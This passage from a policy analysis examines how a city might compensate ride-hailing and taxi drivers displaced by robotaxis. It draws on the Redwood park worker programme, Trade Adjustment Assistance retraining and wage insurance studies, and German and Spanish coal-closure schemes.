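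Many of the extra claims clearly had nothing to do with the park, though the forecasts may also have been too low. In *Congress Should Scale Down Redwood Employee Program Benefits* (1980), the GAO estimated that at least 30 percent of those who qualified did so during temporary stoppages, such as when mills closed for maintenance or bad weather halted logging. Some people qualified after quitting, and others collected payments and then returned to the employer that had laid them off.

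Even so, the programme refused some people whom the park had harmed, because their employers did not meet the legal definitions. Officials told the GAO that this happened at non-timber businesses whose trade had collapsed. A presumption protects only the people on the list, so whoever writes the list has to guess how far the damage will spread.

The programme was also slow to run, despite the presumption. State officials needed employment records going back to 1973 to calculate each payment, and most workers waited 18 months for their health insurance to begin. An agency that doesn't have to investigate why each worker lost their job must still establish where they worked, for how long and at what pay.

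### Whether easy eligibility kept people from working

The best-known complaint about the Redwood programme is that workers tried to get laid off. Six of the seven employers the GAO contacted gave examples of workers asking for a layoff, and one said that 46 of its 47 workers aged 55 or over had asked. Union members normally use their seniority to keep their jobs, but here senior workers seemed to be using it to leave first. Union representatives generally denied that the benefits had made anyone less willing to work. DeForest adds that the park had trouble recruiting crews to repair its streams and old logging roads, work that Congress had hoped the displaced loggers would do.

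These accounts are believable, but they do not show how long people stayed out of work because of the payments. By 1993 the records that could have shown this no longer existed. A severe recession also hit the timber industry in the early 1980s, so many recipients would have struggled to find jobs anyway.

The size of the payments probably did more to discourage work than the presumption did. The programme replaced a worker's full take-home pay until September 1984, and continued to age 65 for anyone who turned 60 by then, so a 58-year-old had little reason to stay at the mill. TAA tested for cause and paid at most 70 percent of previous wages, yet officials in 32 of the 38 states that the GAO asked thought its payments also discouraged work to some extent. The presumption added the chance to choose a layoff and have it attributed to the park.

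Congress had made a similar promise to railway workers a few years earlier, when it merged several bankrupt railroads into one company, Conrail. Almost anyone who worked for those railroads on 2 January 1974 had protection, and could collect even when a strike or a snowstorm cut their pay. Workers with five years' service kept that protection until they were 65. By May 1979, Conrail and other employers had drawn $192 million of the $250 million fund, although some workers had decades of protection left.

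President Carter signed the Redwood law but objected to its benefits. He argued that the government should treat all workers who lose their jobs through no fault of their own equally, unless an overriding national interest justifies an exception. His objection also applies to TAA, because a programme that tests why workers lost their jobs can treat two equally unlucky workers differently. This is a serious argument for better unemployment benefits for everyone. Until those exist, a city designing a scheme for drivers still has to decide which mistakes to risk in determining who qualifies.

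### Weighing the two errors

A stricter eligibility test reduces payments to people who shouldn't receive them, but it also excludes more people who should.

Suppose 1,000 drivers in a city have lost much of their income, 600 because of robotaxis and 400 for unrelated reasons. Under a strict test of cause, 30 percent of the 600 and 5 percent of the 400 qualify for compensation. Under a presumption, 95 percent of the 600 and 80 percent of the 400 qualify. Each successful claim pays $10,000. All of these numbers are invented.

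| | Strict test | Presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed drivers paid | 180 | 570 |
| Harmed drivers refused | 420 | 30 |
| Other drivers paid | 20 | 320 |
| Total payments | $2.0 million | $8.9 million |

Switching to the presumption costs another $6.9 million and reaches 390 more harmed drivers, which is about $17,700 per additional driver. Of that $17,700, $10,000 goes to the harmed driver and $7,700 to people who lost income for other reasons. A city that thinks a wrongful refusal is at least as bad as a wrongful payment should prefer the presumption.

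The answer changes if robotaxis caused only 100 of the 1,000 losses. With the same approval rates, the presumption compensates 65 more harmed drivers, but also 675 more whose losses had other causes. That is over ten wrongful payments for every wrongful refusal it prevents. A presumption therefore makes most sense once robotaxis carry a large share of a city's passengers. When a company has just put its first fifty cars on the road, most drivers' lost income probably has some other cause.

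Leibenluft thinks that TAA's designers worried too much about paying the wrong workers, and he favours presumptive eligibility for future displacement. He also points out that helping people who lost their jobs for other reasons does some good, so the example overstates the cost of wrongful payments. But the cost also depends on the size of each payment, and mistakes in the Redwood programme were expensive because it spent nearly $30,000 per person, unadjusted for inflation.

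A program can also start by requiring proof that automation caused the job losses and presume it later. Senator Max Baucus proposed in 2007 that if three groups in one industry won Trade Adjustment Assistance certification within 180 days, the Labor Department could temporarily certify the whole industry. Stettner supported the idea in 2021 because later groups would not have to file their own petitions. A city could similarly investigate the first claims of job loss from robotaxis and, once a clear pattern appeared, presume the cause in later claims.

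### Drivers who have no layoff date

TAA's rules would exclude most ride-hailing drivers at the first step, because they get fewer trips rather than being laid off. Even if they could petition as a group, an investigator would look for falling sales at the firm, and an app's sales may well rise as robotaxis join it. Uber says total trips are up in Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, where robotaxis and human drivers share its app. Drivers who split their time between two apps might also fail the requirement of 26 weeks with one employer.

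Employed taxi drivers would have a better chance. Stettner recommended a trial based on a 2018 bill, the TAA for Automation Act, which would have extended certification to workers whose own firm replaced them with technology. His version would also have covered job losses caused by a competitor's automation, such as when a taxi company loses passengers to robotaxis. But workers would still have had to show that the technology had caused their group's job losses.

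The Redwood rules suit self-employed drivers better. A city could list the apps and taxi companies in the area where robotaxis operate, and set a qualifying period that ended before it announced the scheme. The Redwood law also let workers combine hours from several listed employers, which would help people who drive for more than one app. It required 1,000 hours over a qualifying period of nearly 15 months, or about 15 and a half hours a week, so a regular part-time driver could have met the test.

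A city's minimum-hours threshold greatly affects how many drivers qualify, because most work part-time. Uber's figures imply that 39 percent of its drivers and couriers work at least 20 hours a week and 15 percent work 40 or more. In a city with 10,000 drivers and the same pattern, a 20-hour rule would admit 3,900 people and a 40-hour rule 1,500. Those figures are worldwide, include couriers and leave out hours on other apps, so the shares in any particular city could be quite different.

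Past trips are probably the best basis for deciding who qualifies, because the apps already record every trip and nobody can add more after the qualifying period has closed. Paying in proportion to past trips or hours avoids the drawback of a fixed threshold, which would give the full amount to someone who averaged 20 hours a week and nothing to someone who averaged 19. A person who drove 10 hours a week would receive a quarter of what a 40-hour driver received, and the city could set a low minimum to avoid processing tiny claims.

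**Past earnings** are a better measure of how much a driver depended on the work. The Institute for Progress's proposal to help only people who earned most of their income from driving would direct money to those with the fewest alternatives. But a woman who makes $18,000 a year from driving and $20,000 from a warehouse job would not qualify, while a man whose only income is $9,000 from driving would, although he can lose only half as much. The rule is reasonable if the aim is to prevent hardship, but it measures loss poorly. It also requires tax records, and officials would have to decide whether to count fares before or after the cost of running the car.

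**A licence** is the simplest test where the city licenses each driver, because the list of names already exists, as it did in ports that kept registers of dockworkers. But a licence proves only that someone was allowed to drive, not that she did, so it is more useful for confirming who a claimant is than for deciding how much she should get.

All three tests identify people who used to drive, but none proves that robotaxis reduced their income. Requiring each claimant to show a drop in earnings would repeat the Redwood mistake, because a driver could create the drop by logging off, just as senior mill workers asked to be laid off. A citywide measure is much harder to manipulate. The scheme could start paying everyone with enough past trips once robotaxis reached a set share of all rides, or once human drivers' total trips fell by a set amount. Average hourly earnings would be a worse trigger,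 because they can hold steady when many drivers have quit and the rest share the remaining trips.

Such a trigger would still pay some people who lost nothing, and it could overpay everyone if robotaxis were only part of the reason for the decline. The Redwood law contains a partial remedy. For contractors, Congress capped the number of workers who could count as affected in any week, based on how much of the firm's 1977 work had involved the new parkland. If 40 percent of the work had, at most 40 percent of the workers who had lost work could count. A city could apply the same principle to the size of payments. If it estimated that robotaxis accounted for 40 percent of the fall in human drivers' trips, it could pay every qualifying driver 40 percent of the typical loss. Officials would need only one estimate for the whole city, and no driver would have to prove why she had lost work.

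## Retraining and wage insurance

A city has to decide what to give the drivers who qualify. Legislators often turn to training. Members of Congress introduced six bills on AI and jobs between March 2025 and March 2026, and GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* lists training as one of the bills' two main priorities. Wage insurance gets less attention, although the evidence for it is stronger than for training among workers around 50. Most of what is known about either comes from TAA, which offered both.

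Retraining takes a worker out of paid work for a year or two in the hope of better pay later, while wage insurance rewards her for going back sooner, even if the new job pays less.

### Two verdicts on TAA's training

The most widely cited evaluation of TAA found that it left workers worse off. The Labor Department commissioned it from the research firms Social Policy Research Associates and Mathematica, and *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) summarizes the results. Every certified worker was entitled to TAA, so the evaluators couldn't refuse it to some of them at random. Instead they matched people who had received substantial help, most of whom had lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006, with people who claimed ordinary unemployment benefits but did not qualify for TAA. The two groups were similar in age, schooling, health, former pay, occupation,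 years with the employer and local area. The evaluators followed them for four years.

About two thirds of the TAA participants took some training, compared with 27 percent of the other group, and they fell far behind that group while they studied. *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (Muhlhausen 2013), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation that urged Congress to let the programme expire, gives the gap for each year.

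| Year after job loss | Participants' earnings compared with the matched group |
|---|---|
| First | −$12,674 |
| Second | −$12,987 |
| Third | −$7,451 |
| Fourth | −$3,273 |

By the fourth year, the participants were working almost as many weeks as the others (33 versus 35, by Mathematica's count) but earning less per hour.

D'Amico and Schochet estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. Participants themselves bore $26,837 of this, because their extra benefits did not make up for the earnings they missed. The rest of society bore the other $26,965, just over half of which was the cost of running the programme. To recover their own losses, participants would have had to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the matched group from the fifth year until they retired. The calculation leaves out any help TAA gave to governments trying to pass trade agreements, which D'Amico and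 Schochet thought could outweigh the loss.

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, found much more favourable results for the same programme. Some Labor Department investigators were more lenient than others, so similar workers could get opposite decisions depending on who handled their petition. Hyman treated this variation as close to random and linked the petitions to Census Bureau earnings records for about 300,000 workers over 20 years.

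Workers who retrained gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings during training. Ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had not retrained. A third of that gain came from higher wages and the rest from more time in work. By the tenth year, however, the two groups had the same annual earnings. The annual advantage faded only in states where training was short, and Hyman suspects that brief vocational courses taught skills that employers soon stopped needing.

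The $50,000 gain about equaled what the government spent over two years, which was about $10,000 a year on tuition and about $15,000 a year on extended unemployment benefits.

2 × ($10,000 + $15,000) = $50,000

Hyman estimates an annual rate of return between zero and 9.1 percent. He considers this a low estimate, partly because not everyone whose petition succeeded used the programme. He also counts the unemployment benefits purely as a cost, which makes sense if the only aim is to raise earnings. But $30,000 of the $50,000 went to displaced workers as income, and a scheme that also aims to compensate them should count that in its favour.

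### Why the two studies disagree

The main problem with the 2012 evaluation is probably selection bias. Only about half of the eligible workers made substantial use of TAA. Someone who found a good job within three weeks had no reason to enroll, so unusually many participants were probably struggling. Matching on age and former pay can't correct for that, because neither shows who already had a job offer.

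The evaluators' checks suggest that the results depend on the comparison group. When they compared participants only with people who had used up their unemployment benefits, the earnings gap in the fourth year disappeared, and participants who had trained with TAA money were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job in the final quarter. That comparison may overstate TAA's effect, since people who exhaust their benefits have had the most trouble finding work. D'Amico and Schochet therefore treat the original estimates as a lower bound and these as an upper bound. Hyman's method largely avoids the problem because a worker's prospects had no influence on which investigator handled her petition.

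The studies also cover different lengths of time. Participants spent an average of nearly 80 weeks in the programme, so a four-year study could follow them for only about two and a half years afterwards. But the longer follow-up can't fully explain the different results, because they already differ widely in the early years, which both studies cover. Participants in the 2012 evaluation fell more than $36,000 behind in four years, while Hyman's trainees gave up only about $10,000 during training. That gap is large even allowing for differences in how the studies measured earnings.

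The 2008 recession probably explains some of the difference. About half of the trainees in the 2012 evaluation finished their courses after it began, whereas more of the matched group had returned to work while employers were still hiring. Hyman's data cover 20 years, including both good and bad economic times.

Hyman's study is the better evidence on whether training can work, because whose petitions were approved depended heavily on chance. Its results apply most directly to borderline petitions, which a lenient investigator would approve and a strict one would refuse. Hyman leaves open whether they would hold for automation. The 2012 evaluation still helps show which participants did worst. Younger participants had caught up with their matched group by the middle of the third year, but older ones had not by the end of the fourth. People who took the income support without any TAA training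 stayed behind throughout. Some of them were close to retirement and had been officially excused from training, so they may never have intended to return to work.

### Sector-based training

Of the participants who had trained for a particular occupation and had a job in the fourth year, only 37 percent were working in that occupation.

Sector-based programmes try to avoid this by choosing an industry that is hiring locally and offers some prospect of promotion, then designing the course with firms that need staff. Trainees learn the occupation and general workplace skills, and get help with finding a job and with problems that might make them drop out. Leibenluft considers the federal government's ordinary training programmes mixed at best, particularly for displaced workers, but reports that considerable research now finds large and lasting benefits from sector-based ones. These programmes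 are expensive because they are intensive, and they depend on strong demand for workers, which training cannot create.

AI makes it harder to predict which occupations employers will keep hiring for. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues examined 1.9 million periods of federally funded training between 2012 and 2024, and compared trainees with similar people who had received only job-search help. For workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, the earnings gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Most of the gain came from moving into less exposed work. Because this is a matched comparison, people who chose training may have differed from those who didn't, as in the 2012 evaluation. AI has also improved a great deal since 2024, so some occupations that looked safe then may no longer be.

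### How wage insurance works

TAA's wage insurance paid half of the difference between a worker's old pay and her new pay:

annual payment = ½ × (old annual pay − new annual pay)

The worker had to be at least 50, and the new job could pay no more than $50,000 a year. Payments lasted up to two years and could not exceed $10,000 in total. These limits applied from 2011 onwards; those for the previous two years were slightly more generous.

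Suppose a woman of 53 loses a job that paid $50,000 and finds one that pays $40,000.

½ × ($50,000 − $40,000) = $5,000 a year

The wage insurance program paid half the gap between a worker's old and new wages, up to a total of $10,000. A worker who moved from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 one received $5,000 a year, which brought her income to $45,000, and reached the maximum after two years. If the new job had paid only $30,000, she would have received $10,000 in the first year and nothing after that. The people who lost the most therefore had the smallest share of their loss covered, although 85 percent of recipients never reached the cap.

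The two years began when the worker started a new job or when her ordinary unemployment benefits ran out, whichever came first. Those benefits usually lasted 26 weeks, so someone who took a year to find work would have had about 18 months of payments left.

Between 2009 and 2021, more than 30,000 people received wage insurance. The average recipient got about $5,600, a small fraction of losses that can exceed $40,000 even among low-wage workers. The main argument for wage insurance is that it gets people back to work sooner. Because the subsidy grows as the new wage falls, it makes a low offer easier to accept. It also makes any offer more valuable, which gives people more reason to look for work.

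### What happened at age 50

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) used the age limit to measure this effect. Workers who lose their jobs just after turning 50 are much like those who lose them slightly earlier, but only the older group could claim wage insurance straight away. The study linked TAA petitions to federal earnings records for 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms. It excluded people who turned 50 in the 18 months after losing their jobs, because those people could have become eligible while still looking for work.

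Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, and people who receive them tend to work less. To separate the two effects, the study compared approved workers with workers whose petitions the Labor Department had refused, who faced the same disability rules but could not claim wage insurance. Subtracting the change at 50 among refused workers from the change among approved workers leaves the effect of wage insurance. The figures below are for two years after the job loss, in percentage points.

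| | Change at 50, approved workers | Change at 50, refused workers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings as a share of old earnings | +7.0 | −7.1 | 14.1 |
| Share in work | +8.8 | −7.7 | 16.5 |

About half of each difference comes from the drop among refused workers, so it matters a great deal whether disability rules caused that drop. Hyman and colleagues had a good test, because the rules loosen again at 55, when nothing changes for wage insurance. If the rules were the cause, employment among approved workers should fall at that age. It did, by about as much as it had fallen among refused workers at 50.

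Over four years, eligible workers earned $18,260 more than they would have otherwise, excluding the insurance payments. That is an increase of about 27 percent over the $68,630 earned by workers just too young to qualify. About two thirds of the gain came from more time in work. Eligible workers found a new job about three months sooner on average, and their advantage in employment had faded by the end of the fourth year. The main estimate comes from firms whose workers were especially likely to use the scheme. Stricter or looser restrictions produced estimates between about $12,000 and $22,000.

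The programme also appears to have paid for itself. Averaged over all eligible workers, including those who never claimed, the payments cost about $2,970 per worker and administration another $149. The government gained $10,818 per worker, slightly more than half from lower spending on unemployment benefits and the rest from taxes on the extra earnings.

$10,818 − ($2,970 + $149) = $7,699

This result excludes any savings on disability benefits, which would improve it further. It remained positive when the study left out the refused workers and used only the change among approved ones.

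Hyman and colleagues warn against assuming that a much larger scheme would work as well. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people making new unemployment claims were eligible for wage insurance, so their quicker return to work had little effect on anyone else. If most displaced workers received the same subsidy, some would take jobs that other people would have got, and employers might offer lower pay.

Deadlines for finding work or applying also seem to matter. A Canadian trial paid 75 percent of the wage gap, considerably more than TAA, but only to people who found full-time work within 26 weeks. A German scheme required workers to apply before they started the new job. Few people took part in either, and neither had a clear effect on employment. Hardly anyone used TAA's own pilot before 2009, which also had a 26-week deadline. Under the later rules, more than 30 percent of the eligible workers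 who found a job took longer than 26 weeks, so that deadline would have excluded them. Research on long spells without work suggests that these workers are also the most likely to suffer lasting losses.

### Worse jobs, and younger workers

Hyman and colleagues found no sign that wage insurance, by subsidizing low pay, pushes people into poor jobs where they remain after the subsidy ends. Eligible workers earned about as much as ineligible workers in their first full quarter back at work. The two groups' new employers were similar in size and age, and the workers had similar pay growth and later worked for a similar number of firms. The study can rule out a fall of more than 3 percent in the typical pay of firms like those that hired the eligible workers.

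This is probably because job offers tend to get worse the longer a person is out of work. An eligible worker who accepted a less attractive offer in the first few months may have done no worse than if she had held out for a year and then had to settle. Wage insurance also did not help people move from declining industries into growing ones, which supporters had hoped it would do by supporting workers while they learned on the job. Most displaced workers changed industry whether or not they were eligible.

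*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) is a little less reassuring about the long run. It compares workers in Virginia who lost their jobs at 50 to 54 with those who lost them at 45 to 49, in a sample of 2,030. The older group was more likely to be in work for the first three years. After that the difference disappeared, and the older group's earnings relative to their previous pay were the same as the younger group's or slightly lower. This comparison is rougher than the one at age 50, because people in their early fifties would probably have done somewhat worse anyway.

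As the Virginia study helps show, workers just under 50 in the larger study could still use TAA's training and extended unemployment benefits, and many were studying during the years when the older workers pulled ahead. If Hyman is right about training, they would have made up some of the difference later. The $18,260 is therefore the benefit of adding wage insurance to an offer of retraining, measured over a period that includes the time spent training but may miss some of the later gains.

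For a worker of about 50, wage insurance still looks like the better choice, since it produced results sooner and at no net cost to the government. This is much less clear for a worker of 30, because TAA never paid wage insurance to anyone under 50 and so provides no direct evidence about younger people. A 30-year-old has more to lose from taking the first job available, because a bad start in a new trade could hold back her pay for decades. She also has more time to benefit from learning a new trade, and training has a better record with younger workers than with older ones, so there is less reason to steer her away from it. On the other hand, Hyman and colleagues think younger workers might use the subsidy to change industries, as its supporters had hoped. A city could reasonably offer younger drivers either training or wage insurance, but the wage insurance would be an experiment.

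### What each would do for a displaced driver

Ride-hailing drivers are harder to retrain than factory workers, Pombo (2026) argues in *Comment on the Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026*, written for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the rollout of robotaxis. He objects to a District of Columbia bill that would put part of a charge on driverless miles into retraining. According to Lyft figures he cites, 88 percent of the company's drivers spent fewer than 20 hours a week on the app in 2024, and 91 percent also had another job or were studying. The federal government judges training programmes by whether they get people into full-time work, which most of these drivers aren't looking for.

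Pombo also doubts that a programme could find the right people. When trips become scarcer, some drivers give up and others never start, and no record shows who they are. He adds that 40 retraining programmes in other countries raised employment by an average of only 2.6 percentage points.

Pombo is right about the typical driver, but other drivers need help more. His figures imply that 12 percent of Lyft's drivers work at least 20 hours a week on that app alone, or 1,200 people in a city with 10,000 drivers. Others reach 20 hours by also driving for Uber. A scheme based on past trips would identify these people without having to trace those who decided never to start driving. Hyman's results for Trade Adjustment Assistance are also more encouraging than the averages Pombo quotes.

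His objection is still a good reason not to reserve a fixed share of the money for courses. Someone who drives ten hours a week alongside another job would probably prefer cash, and the city has little reason to insist on anything else. Training makes more sense as an option for people who drove long hours and want a different kind of work.

Those people would then need a job that lasts. The easiest move for a taxi driver is into other driving, such as delivery or trucking. D'Amico and Schochet found that people who trained for transport work were among the most likely to get a job in their field, so administrators who measured success by placements would have an incentive to send drivers there. But companies are trying to automate delivery vehicles and trucks too. The $50,000 earnings gain that Hyman found built up over ten years, and a driver who retrains for a job that disappears after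 three could lose more from the time out of work than she gains from retraining.

Work in health care is probably a safer choice, but qualifying for it can take much longer, and a displaced driver needs an income in the meantime. TAA trainees had extended unemployment benefits. Most self-employed drivers have no unemployment insurance, so a city would have to pay them an allowance. Equitable Growth, the think tank that published Leibenluft's paper, points out that governments opened unemployment benefits to gig workers during the pandemic, so the administrative obstacles can be overcome. An allowance would still make each training place far more expensive than the tuition alone.

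Wage insurance avoids the problem of choosing an occupation, but it needs a reliable figure for what the driver used to earn. A factory worker's wage is on record, but the apps record only what they paid a driver, not what she spent on her car. Suppose an app paid her $48,000 in the year before the robotaxis arrived, she spent $18,000 of that on the car, and she now takes a job that pays $26,000. She has lost $4,000 a year, but comparing her new wage with the app's records would put the loss at $22,000.

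| Old pay used in the formula | Gap | Annual payment |
|---|---|---|
| After car costs, $30,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Before car costs, $48,000 | $22,000 | $11,000 |

Using the app's figure would pay her nearly three times her actual loss. Tax returns would be more accurate if drivers reported all their costs and income, but it would be simpler to subtract a standard amount for every mile the app recorded.

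A more serious limitation is that wage insurance does little for people whose pay was already low. A driver who cleared $15 an hour and takes a warehouse job at the same rate has no gap in her hourly wage, however many months she spent looking for the job. The formula could use annual earnings instead, but then it would pay people more for working fewer hours, unless it also required them to work full time. TAA required full-time work, or at least 20 hours a week alongside approved training. That rule would exclude a driver who kept some of her old trips and added a part-time job.

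Another Canadian experiment suggests a way around both problems. The Self-Sufficiency Project paid people half of the gap between their new earnings and a fixed benchmark, whatever they had earned before. Hyman and colleagues report that it affected employment and earnings very similarly to TAA's wage insurance and also paid for itself. If a city set the benchmark at $40,000 for full-time work, a former driver in a $31,000 job would receive $4,500 a year, and the city wouldn't need to know her old wage. Some recipients would be paid more than they had lost, so a benchmark is better suited to getting people back to work than to compensating them accurately.

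A city may also not get its money back. More than half of the government's savings under TAA came from paying less in unemployment benefits, and a city scheme would not produce that saving for drivers who were never entitled to them. The extra tax would still cover the payments if drivers responded as TAA workers did. But Hyman and colleagues assumed a federal income tax rate of 15 percent and a state rate of 4.3 percent, so most of that tax would go to the federal government, and the city could lose money even if the scheme paid for itself across all levels of government.

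Wage insurance also pays nothing to people who don't find another job. Among TAA workers just under 50, about 20 percent had not gone back to work within four years, and eligibility for wage insurance made almost no difference to that share. A driver in her sixties is more likely than those workers to end up without a job.

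## Early retirement, severance and regional money in coal closures

European governments that closed coal mines rarely expected the oldest miners to find other work, and paid many of them an income until their pensions began. They gave younger miners severance pay or help with moving to another job, and gave the mining regions money for roads, research centres and new businesses. In Germany, which has published the most detailed figures, far more money is going to the regions than to the workers.

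### Germany's bridge payment

German law requires coal-fired power to end by 2038. Older workers who lose their jobs to the closures can claim the *Anpassungsgeld* ("adjustment money"), a bridge payment from the federal government. Revierwende's *Anpassungsgeld* (2023), a guide from a trade union project in the coal regions, explains the rules. A worker must be at least 58 when the job ends and must have worked for an affected company on 30 September 2019. The payments last up to five years and stop when the worker can first draw a pension, usually at 63.

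The monthly payment depends on the pension rights a worker has built up, so a long career on good pay brings a larger one. Agreements between unions and employers top it up. Drawing a German pension early normally reduces it, so the government pays extra contributions to cancel the reduction. Recipients may take another job, though not with their old company or its close partners, and they lose 30 cents of the payment for every euro they earn. Their earnings and the payment together can't exceed their old pay.

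Under these rules, nobody can qualify by joining a coal company after the 2019 date, and the company must confirm that a closure under the coal law led to the dismissal. That test alone would exclude a 60-year-old whose part of the company stays open, so the rules also let her retire with the payment if a younger colleague from a closing unit takes over her job. One payment then gives the older worker an income and keeps the younger one in work. A city could not easily copy this for drivers, because when an older driver stops working, her trips go to whoever is nearby.

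The government expects to spend about €5 billion on up to 40,000 workers in mines and power stations, or about €125,000 each. Workers can enter the scheme until the end of 2043, five years after the last coal plant must close, because land restoration will continue after production ends.

A 58-year-old American driver would need a similar payment for about four years, until Social Security pensions can start at 62. At $1,500 a month, that would cost $72,000. Claiming at 62 also lowers the pension for life, so a city that followed the German example would have to make up that reduction too. It would probably need a different formula for the monthly amount, because many self-employed drivers report little income after deducting the cost of the car and so have small pension rights.

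### Pensions that companies would have paid for

Much of the Anpassungsgeld replaces money that older miners would have received anyway. Before the scheme became law, researchers at the Berlin climate institute MCC and Germany's Institute for Employment Research studied how workers in the lignite (soft brown coal) industry had been retiring. MCC's *Coal power companies to profit from early-retirement programme* (2019) reports that more than half of the workers in the two largest mining regions already retired before 58 at their companies' expense. Without the scheme, the companies would have spent about €1.7 billion on early retirement by 2038.

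The researchers estimated that the proposed state scheme would cost €2.8 billion over the same period, assuming payments of 85 percent of former pay. They found that it would not reduce the workforce any faster, and concluded that taxpayers would be covering costs that were the companies' responsibility. The final rules set the payments differently, so the €2.8 billion is not a forecast of actual government spending.

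The change to statutory payments gave workers some security, because a coal company with no future business might have failed before it had paid everyone's early pension. But the government could have guaranteed what the companies owed instead of taking over the payments itself. This waste is unlikely with robotaxis, because ride-hailing apps don't pay their drivers early pensions. It could still happen at a taxi company or public transport agency that already has obligations to its older employees.

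### What a lost coal job costs

Early retirement also doesn't help younger miners, who may lose more. *The Welfare Costs of Job Loss and Decarbonization* (Haywood, Janser and Koch, 2021) estimates the loss at different ages, using German social security records for about 140,000 people who worked in lignite mining for at least six months between 1975 and 2017.

The study compares the future income a miner can expect in a coal job with what the miner can expect after becoming unemployed. Both amounts depend on pay, the chance of losing a job and the chance of retiring. The second also depends on unemployment benefits, how long it takes to find work and what the new job pays. The study discounts future income at 5 percent a year.

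€257,000 − €102,000 = €155,000

That loss equals 5.8 years' pay. Former miners earned about 27 percent less in their new jobs, which were also much less secure. At the rates in the data, a coal worker would lose a job once in 37 years on average, compared with once in about seven years elsewhere. Haywood and colleagues recalculated the loss as if the new jobs had matched coal jobs in pay, security or both.

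| Assumption about new jobs | Loss per worker |
|---|---|
| Actual pay and security | €155,283 |
| Same pay as in coal | €128,240 |
| Same security as in coal | €64,800 |
| Same pay and security | €3,411 |

Haywood and colleagues conclude from the last row that time out of work accounts for less than 3 percent of the loss, which is probably too low. The average miner needed three and a half years to find another job, and unemployment benefits replaced only 60 percent of pay in the first year, so someone on average coal pay would lose about €10,600 in that year alone. The model leaves out most of this cost because it assumes people can retire from a job but not from unemployment, so years spent looking for work don't shorten the career that follows. They still show convincingly that a miner who quickly finds another job can lose a great deal if it pays less and doesn't last.

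Workers aged 31 to 49 had the largest losses, about €337,000 on average, compared with about €198,000 for those aged 50 and over and €148,000 for those under 31. These figures come from separate estimates for men, so they don't average out to €155,000. Middle-aged miners had worked their way up to high pay and could have expected to keep it for years. Yet a miner who loses his job at 45 gets no Anpassungsgeld, however long he has worked underground or in an opencast pit.

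The results apply only partly to drivers. German miners' largest loss was job security, and a ride-hailing driver has no secure, well-paid job to lose. A taxi driver with a long-standing job at one company is a closer match, but usually earns less than the miners did.

### Paying people to change jobs

Haywood and colleagues propose wage insurance for coal workers under 60. If a miner moved to a job that paid less, the government would cover the whole difference for five years. They estimate that 4,793 people would use it before a coal exit in 2030, at a cost of €615 million. They also estimate that it would reduce miners' combined losses by 92 percent, or about €2 billion. MCC's *Coal phase-out could be cheaper than currently implemented in Germany* (2024) compares the cost with the €1.6 billion of the Anpassungsgeld budget that it attributes to lignite mining.

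The gap between the two totals is misleading, because the cost per person is almost the same.

€615 million ÷ 4,793 = €128,000

Wage insurance is cheaper mainly because it pays fewer people. In the estimate, thousands of other miners retire as they always have, and the companies bear the cost of any early retirement. This saves taxpayers money, but some of the saving only shifts costs back to the companies and is no gain for the country as a whole. The more important gain is that people who change jobs keep producing and earn most of their own income. Lusatia, a mining region in eastern Germany, is short of skilled workers, so paying experienced people to leave work at 58 is especially wasteful there.

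The 92 percent reduction is largely an assumption. Haywood and colleagues treat everyone who moves to another job as fully protected, although the payments end after five years and the new job remains less secure. They also assume that miners who still have a job would move elsewhere as readily as unemployed miners do. When they halved the assumed rate of moving, the number of participants fell by only about 15 percent, and the benefits were still two to three times the cost. But few people used Germany's earlier wage insurance, so even the lower rate may be optimistic.

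The American results at age 50 strengthen this simulation's case for wage insurance because they come from people who received it. Together, the two studies support offering wage insurance to middle-aged workers and reserving early retirement for people with little chance of finding another job. They don't show that wage insurance would remove nearly all of a miner's loss.

Waiting also reduces the total loss, because miners retire in the meantime. Haywood and colleagues put it at €4.15 billion if all lignite mining had stopped at once, €2.19 billion for an exit in 2030 and €1.45 billion for 2038. They write in their abstract that exiting in 2030 instead of 2038 raises the loss by a third, but by these totals the increase is about half. Koch argues that the climate damage avoided is worth many times the economic cost of the exit, so the miners' losses are a better reason to compensate them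 than to keep burning coal.

### Severance in Spain

Spain closed most of its remaining coal mines at the end of 2018, when European rules required mines that depended on subsidies to shut or repay the money. That October, the government, unions and mine owners agreed that miners could retire from the age of 48 if they met certain conditions. The others could take €10,000 plus 35 days' pay for each year worked.

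Suppose a miner of 40 had worked for 15 years and earned €30,000 a year.

€10,000 + 15 × 35 × (€30,000 ÷ 365) = €53,000

That is about 21 months' pay. A lump sum arrives when the job ends, so the miner can use it to move house, study or start a business, and it doesn't shrink if he finds work quickly. But its size doesn't depend on how much he goes on to lose.

The age limit makes a large difference. A 48-year-old miner who received even half of the same salary until 63 would get €225,000 in total, more than four times the severance in the example. The 40-year-old has longer to rebuild a career, but the German estimates suggest that people his age lose the most. A scheme could avoid this sharp divide by raising severance gradually with age.

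Studies have followed the earnings of miners in Germany and Britain, but none appears to have done so for these Spanish miners. The agreement may have won the governing party votes in mining areas, but that does not show that the miners found good jobs.

Spain also set up job banks, which are registers of displaced workers whom companies can recruit for projects such as restoring old mines. They are most useful to people who don't qualify for early retirement, including contractors' staff at coal power stations. A register makes hiring easier but can't create vacancies. The number of people hired through it also doesn't show how many would have found work without it.

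### Money for mining regions

A mine closure also hurts people who never worked in the mine, such as the owners of local shops. Spain responded with just transition agreements, which bring national, regional and local authorities together to plan investment in areas losing mines or power stations. The plans typically combine restoring land, supporting new businesses and training workers. The 2018 deal included about €250 million for mining areas.

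When a coal power station closes, its connection to the electricity grid is valuable to companies that want to build wind and solar farms. In the Andorra area of Aragon, the Spanish government awarded the connection through a competition that considered local jobs and training as well as the energy projects. In 2022 it chose Endesa, which had owned the coal plant. A city that limits the number of robotaxis could similarly consider what each operator offers displaced drivers when it awards permits, provided it checks later that the operator keeps its promises.

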